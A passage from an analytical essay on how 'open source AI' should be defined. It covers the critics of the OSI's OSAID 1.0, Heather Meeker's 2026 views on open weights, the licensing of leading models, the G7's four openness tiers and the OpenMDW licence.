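Reda thinks that limiting developers to public domain works would not solve the problem, because the public domain differs between countries. The first version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. Copying a work only has to be legal where the copying takes place, but publishing it online has to be legal wherever people can access it.

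This is a strong argument against requiring developers to republish everything, but it does not show that a model without its data gives users all four freedoms. Schneier accepts that medical data and federated learning are real difficulties, and would call models trained with them "open weights". That would make Meeker's 2023 term a label for models that fall short of open source, whereas her project had presented open weights as an adaptation of the four freedoms in its own right. The project had also set aside the question of how to clear rights in training data, which Reda's argument shows a disclosure rule would soon have to address.

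Johnston's position is less strict than his rhetoric suggests. He agreed that requiring openly licensed data would exclude too many models, and asked instead that people be able to get the data when they train. Reda's news articles could pass that test because anyone can still collect them, but the patient records could not. Johnston also accepts that a model would stop complying if its data disappeared, which worried the OSI. A Linux distribution would likewise stop complying if the server with its source code failed. The alternative for models was a second label, such as "Open Source AI Lite".

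That rule would protect the right to rebuild a model, but it would make the label unstable. A company could build a product on an open source model that lost its status a year later because a website closed. The OSI's rule avoids this because a description stays valid after the data is gone, although the description is then much harder to use.

### Did the OSI publish too early?

Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, Bradley Kühn (2024) objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that version 1.0 does not ensure that the public can reproduce how developers built AI systems. He blamed the requirement that existing models be able to meet the definition, which he thought gave too much influence to companies that would profit from the “open source” label.

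Kühn was less certain than Schneier about the right rule. He considered public, freely licensed training data the ideal and the preferred form for modification, but was not yet sure it was the only acceptable arrangement. He expected an answer to take at least a decade, and pointed out that the original OSD came long after companies had begun using free software. He wanted the OSI to reissue its text as "recommendations", and planned to run for its board on that platform. He argued that once companies relied on version 1.0, the OSI would find it nearly impossible to tighten the rule and take the label away from them.

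Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir gave the opposing view in the Open Source Initiative's press release. She conceded that the treatment of data might not be perfect, but warned that a pure standard that no model builder would meet could backfire. In her 2023 post, Meeker also favored moving quickly, because waiting a decade would have left developers and users to rely on each company's own use of the word "open". Kühn doubted that publishing the definition would change this, since the OSI has no trademark on "open source" and can't stop Meta from using it.

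### Who decides, and whether to use the name

In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell focused on the words "OSI-approved". He observed that the OSD never mentions the OSI. A licence could therefore be open source before the OSI had reviewed it, and the OSI has sometimes refused to approve licences merely because they duplicated others. Version 1.0 makes approval part of the definition. A developer could release all the data, code and weights under a new licence that allows everything, and the release would still not meet the definition until the OSI approved the licence.

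This approval requirement would apply to a model under the 2023 Open Weights licence, and it gives the OSI's decision on the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW more weight than an ordinary licence review. The FAQ explains that the definition says "terms" because the legal mechanism for weights is still uncertain, and that approved terms must guarantee the four freedoms. It does not explain why a licence that guarantees them should also need the OSI's approval. One possible reason is that companies such as Meta would otherwise vouch for their own terms. Mitchell, who had stayed out of the drafting, thought the wording might have been accidental. In 2023, Meeker had described a more modest role for her own project, hoping to help the discussion without controlling it.

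Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, doubted that there should be an open source AI definition at all. In *The Narrows Bridge*, written while the OSI was still working on release candidates, he argued that "open source" describes source code, while an AI project also includes data and weights, which differ from code in function and in law. He thought any definition would need compromises, and that people who disliked them might lose trust in the original OSD. The compromises would also be hard to defend in public, because critics could say in one sentence that the OSI did not require the data, while the OSI had to explain four classes of it. Meta had ignored the old definition, so he saw little reason to expect it to follow a new one. He proposed a new name instead.

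Of the 2024 critics, O'Grady came closest to Meeker's 2023 argument that the rules for software do not apply directly to models. Others started from the same premise but reached a different conclusion. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says that models have no human-written source code, and treats this as a reason to support the OSI's special definition. The lack of source code shows that the OSD needs to be interpreted or replaced for AI, but it does not show which.

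Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, told The New Stack (*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, 2024) that the existing definition could apply to AI, including the training data, and that the OSI should have published a procedure for applying it instead of a new definition.

A new name would also have left regulators to decide what the AI Act's exceptions for open source AI covered. In the OSI's record of the process, Cailean Osborne, a member of the Pythia group, cited those exceptions as a reason for urgency. In a later post, RedMonk proposed a scale of openness that reserves the name "Open Source AI" for models with full training code, with or without the data, and puts "Open Weights AI" below it.

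## 2026: Meeker's account of open-source AI, tested

The phrase "open weights" is more widely used than Meeker's definition of it. In July 2026 senior US officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that within about a week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. The letter had "Open Weights" in its title.

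The Open Source Initiative credits Meeker on its page about open weights, writing that her 2023 definition "formalized many of these conversations" by clarifying how people may use and distribute a model's final weights. But it ranks open weights below open source AI, because users get neither the training code nor full details of the data. It accepts that weights alone may be enough for some low-stakes applications, but not for healthcare, autonomous vehicles or financial underwriting.

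### Two definitions with nearly the same name

Meeker's Open Weights Definition was based on the view that weights need a framework of their own. Sam Johnston's similarly named Open Weight Definition, a 2025 draft, holds instead that a model does have a source, its training data, and that the existing rules therefore work well enough. It changes as little of the OSD as possible. Under the draft, a developer should say "open weight" instead of "open source" when the training data is unavailable or lacks a suitable licence.

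Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and its entire dataset under permissive licences. Under the 2023 licence, the weights are open with or without the dataset. Under the 2025 draft, the developer can call the model open source because the source is available, but if she later withdraws the dataset, the model drops to "open weight". Meeker meant her term as a standard to reach, whereas Johnston's term describes a model that falls short of open source.

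The draft concedes that its premise is hard to apply to models that keep learning while people use them. Their training data changes, so there is no fixed dataset to treat as the source.

### The Stanford interview

Meeker gave her fullest recent account in the interview with Irene Liu for Stanford Law School's podcast *AI Sidebar*. The transcript is undated, but Liu asks about the companies' letter, so they spoke in late July 2026 at the earliest.

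Liu first asked Meeker what open source AI means. Meeker said a model has no source because developers train it instead of writing it. She described the result as "big piles of linear algebra", a phrase she borrowed from someone she knows. She thinks the transparency and reproducibility of open source software do not carry over to AI, because a finished model is a black box and is extremely difficult to reproduce even with all the original materials.

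She then reduced the subject to three questions: whether the training software is available, what rights people have in the weights, and what rights to the data, or information about it, they have. She called the software the easy part, since developers make almost all AI with open source software that anyone can get. Rights in the weights are a matter of licensing. She called data "the sticking point". The dispute is over whether a developer must provide the data or only describe it, and she compared it to the gap between a buyer's bid and a seller's asking price.

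Meeker said that providing all the data is "probably functionally impossible" for most of the models anybody cares about using. This is an argument against requiring it, but she did not endorse the alternative. She named the OSI as the most notable body to have attempted a definition and summarised its approach, without saying whether version 1.0 was right.

She also had reservations about the term "open weights", which she had helped to launch. People who use it are probably not being clear, she said, because someone who obtains the weights can't tell from them how the model works. The OSI, by contrast, allows that weights offer some insight. For Meeker, the openness of weights is a matter of rights, but people mean different things by that too. Some mean the freedom to do anything with the weights, and many mean only that the weights are free of charge. She did not mention her 2023 definition.

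She was more definite on policy. She welcomed the letter, leaned against central control of open models, and said they were not inherently riskier than proprietary ones. She said any risk they pose comes from their being uncontrolled, not from their being open. That distinction is hard to maintain for weights, because a developer can't take them back after publishing them.

Meeker would like any model that a government uses to be open, because taxpayers pay for it and its decisions affect their lives. She left the meaning of "open" to "whatever definition they come up with". If downloadable weights were enough to meet that definition, a benefits office could comply and a rejected applicant would still have no way to examine how the model behind the decision was trained. Meeker had raised this problem in her 2023 essay for the OSI. In the interview she hoped that developers would disclose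 how they train their models, which can expose biased training, and that research would make the models themselves easier to inspect. If AI became that transparent, she said, open models would be the safest kind.

### Her questions applied to real models

The software question is harder than Meeker suggested. The general-purpose libraries are free, but each developer also writes its own code for filtering data and running the training, and chooses the settings. The Open Source Initiative says in its FAQ that the OSD never required developers to supply a compiler because compilers are standardised. Training code isn't standardised, so version 1.0 requires it. At one point Meeker described the requirement as having to "say what software you use", but naming the software isn't enough to meet version 1.0.

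Meeker said that open-weight models under open source licences were starting to rival the big providers. The licences of the strongest models in summer 2026 only partly support this claim. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk found it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one widely used index. Its licence is more restrictive than its predecessor K2's, which RedMonk had already declined to call open source despite the MIT branding. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

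Meta did much the same in October. It released the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own licence with commercial restrictions, according to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion page from a European series of events on open source law. Nvidia is an exception, because it released its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra under the permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence. But several of the leading models fail on rights, regardless of what their developers disclose about the data.

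Most of the others fall short on data. Participants in an EOLE workshop in June 2026 said that users can't see the training data behind open-weight models, though they thought this was fine for a large share of applications. They could name only a few truly open source models, including Apertus and Ai2's OLMo, and did not consider them frontier models.

OLMo does well on all three questions. It passed when the OSI's volunteers tested the draft definition in 2024, as did Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) uses OLMo as the example of a project developing models "trained entirely on open datasets". "Open" needs qualifying, because only some of Ai2's earlier dataset Dolma was free of copyright and privacy questions. The volunteers' result covers only the 2024 version of OLMo, so each later release would need its own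 check.

The other results complicate Meeker's remark that data is the sticking point. The OSI thought BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms, so the obstacle for those three was rights in the model. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. These results are not certifications. The OSI says it will keep reviewing legal documents but not individual systems, so there is no official list of open source AI.

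When Liu asked whether any company offered a truly open source language model, Meeker said she didn't really know of one she would call "fully open source", because of the problem of "recreating the data and providing the data". Five models had passed the OSI's test by then, so her standard appears to be stricter than version 1.0. One of the five, Pythia, was trained on the Pile, a dataset that went offline after a copyright complaint. That would disqualify Pythia if developers had to provide their data rather than just describe it.

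OLMo is harder to exclude. It would fall short if "fully" required undisputed rights in every document or the ability to rebuild exactly the same model, but by Meeker's own account of reproduction, the second requirement would rule out practically every model. She was discussing models that companies want to use, so she may not have been thinking of OLMo. She was answering a question rather than proposing a rule, and we can't tell from her answer which of these explanations is right.

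### Size, law or secrecy

Meeker said publishing the training data was "functionally impossible" because developers build these models from "massive amounts of data". Size makes publication expensive, but it is a weak reason to call it impossible. EOLE's page cites Common Corpus 2.5, a public dataset from the company Pleias with about 2.27 trillion tokens, more than the 1.4 trillion Meta used for its largest first-generation LLaMA model. At roughly four bytes per token, Common Corpus takes up about nine terabytes. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3's weights, which would take up nearly three terabytes at one byte each. A dataset ten times the size of Common Corpus would be slow to download and costly to host, but hosting would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train a leading model on it.

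The legal reasons are stronger. Copyright problems dominated the 2024 debate, but the Open Source Initiative also points out that patients may let developers train on their records without agreeing to publication. Italy claims a state copyright in Michelangelo's *David*, so a dataset of photographs may be lawful elsewhere but not there. Any very large dataset will also contain some copyrighted work by accident. In May 2026, RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* reported no consensus on data licences, or even on who should judge them.

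Meeker's account depends heavily on the word "all", because one document that a developer may not republish makes full publication impossible, even if the developer could lawfully publish the other 99%. Pleias avoids the problem by collecting only text that it describes as public domain or permissively licensed. But nobody has shown that such text is enough to build a model as capable as Kimi K3. EOLE's participants also saw a gap in open data for post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

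A company may choose to withhold data that it could lawfully publish, either because the selection is valuable to competitors or because disclosure would invite lawsuits. RedMonk discusses distillation, which a developer might also prefer to hide. In distillation, one model is trained on another's answers, sometimes in breach of the other company's terms of service. American officials accused Chinese developers of this in 2026, though RedMonk called the accusations unsubstantiated. Outsiders who see only that a dataset is missing can't tell whether the law prevented its release or the developer chose to keep it secret. A rule that excuses developers from publishing data therefore has to specify which reasons are acceptable.

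### The G7's four tiers

On 29 May, the G7's digital and technology ministers adopted such a rule, a non-binding set of terms for describing how open an AI model is (G7, 2026). The terms set out four tiers, all of which require release free of charge. The ministers name no models, so the examples below are inferred from the licences and data already described.

| Tier | Licence for the weights | Training code | Training data | Likely example |
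|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Released | All released | OLMo, if all its data is openly licensed |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Released | Released, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible | A medical model trained partly on patient records |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required | Qwen 3.8-Max, 27-billion version |
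| Weights Available AI | Restricted | Not required | Not required | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open |

The last two tiers separate two meanings of "free" that Meeker said people confuse. Both kinds of weights are free of charge, but only "Open Weights" leaves users free to do as they like. Her "fully open source" is closest to the top tier. She treats the impossibility of publishing some data as a reason fully open models are so hard to find, whereas the G7 makes an exception for it, so a developer who can't publish patient records may still use the name "Open Source AI".

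Unlike the OSAID, the G7 accepts a description only in place of data that a developer can't share. A company that could publish its private archive but prefers not to can satisfy the wording of OSAID 1.0, but it cannot reach the G7's second tier.

The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the G7 text over three months, acknowledges the difference. Yet it had already moved towards the stricter rule in its own explanations, which add conditions that are not in the text of version 1.0. Its open weights page says that open source AI includes the full training dataset "when legally possible", and its 2025 conference report says the definition requires the complete data, or detailed information when distribution isn't possible.

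The G7 ministers do not define "technically impossible" in their rule. A developer could argue, as Meeker did, that a dataset is too big to share. If regulators accepted that argument for any large model, the exception would cover most of the data the rule was meant to get developers to share.

### What OpenMDW settles

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence addresses only the second of Meeker's questions. It grants broad rights in whatever a developer releases, including data. But *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (Linux Foundation, 2025) describes the components as "covered but not required", so a developer can apply the licence to weights alone, as with Meeker's 2023 licence. The Linux Foundation wrote it with Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but this did not commit Meta to using it, as the licence for Muse Spark Open shows.

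Adoption has been respectable. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a post on the project's blog, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August.

The lawyers reviewing version 1.1 for the OSI were less welcoming. In the thread on Dolan's submission, Pamela Chestek objected that a user could lose the licence, and possibly an entire business, for failing to perform "an impossible task". The licence grants rights only to users who comply with it, and makes them solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model. If she meant clearing those rights, the licence leaves users with a problem that even the developer, who knows what is in the dataset, could not solve.

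In the discussion of Dolan's request, Richard Fontana argued that OpenMDW works as a "plain old software license" and that the OSI should not invent a looser standard for it. Another participant replied that there is no looser standard, because the OSI judges AI licences against both the OSD and the OSAID. By the time RedMonk wrote about the thread, it had passed 90 messages and approval was in doubt. If the OSI did approve OpenMDW, a model released under it without its training code and data information would have an OSI-approved licence but would not be open source AI under version 1.0 of the OSAID. Many buyers would probably miss the distinction.

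### Revising the definition

The OSI has been considering changes since the year after the release. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) describes a session that would report on recommendations to the OSI's board for "clear and actionable steps" toward an updated version. At the time, Maffulli still held that an AI system, like software, either is open source or isn't. A year later, the OSI helped write a G7 text that describes openness as a spectrum. RedMonk agreed with the G7 ministers, arguing that code can be simply open or closed but that a model cannot, because code is only a small part of it. The two views are compatible if "Open Source AI" is a single point on the spectrum, but the OSI and the G7 now put that point in slightly different places.

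Duane O'Brien, Maffulli's successor, announced a talk for August 2026 called "The Open Source AI Definition: Where Do We Go From Here". In *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report*, O'Brien (2026) also wrote that a new fellowship would be the main driver of the OSI's work on AI.

That programme includes a series of small discussions, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) scheduled for Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). The OSI invited views on the future of the definition and hoped to learn where people agree and disagree. It holds the salons under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so accounts will be anonymous, like the recap of the June 2023 meeting that Meeker attended. On 10 November the OSI published a post about the first salon, subtitled "Shaping the OSAID,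 Together". Its website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.
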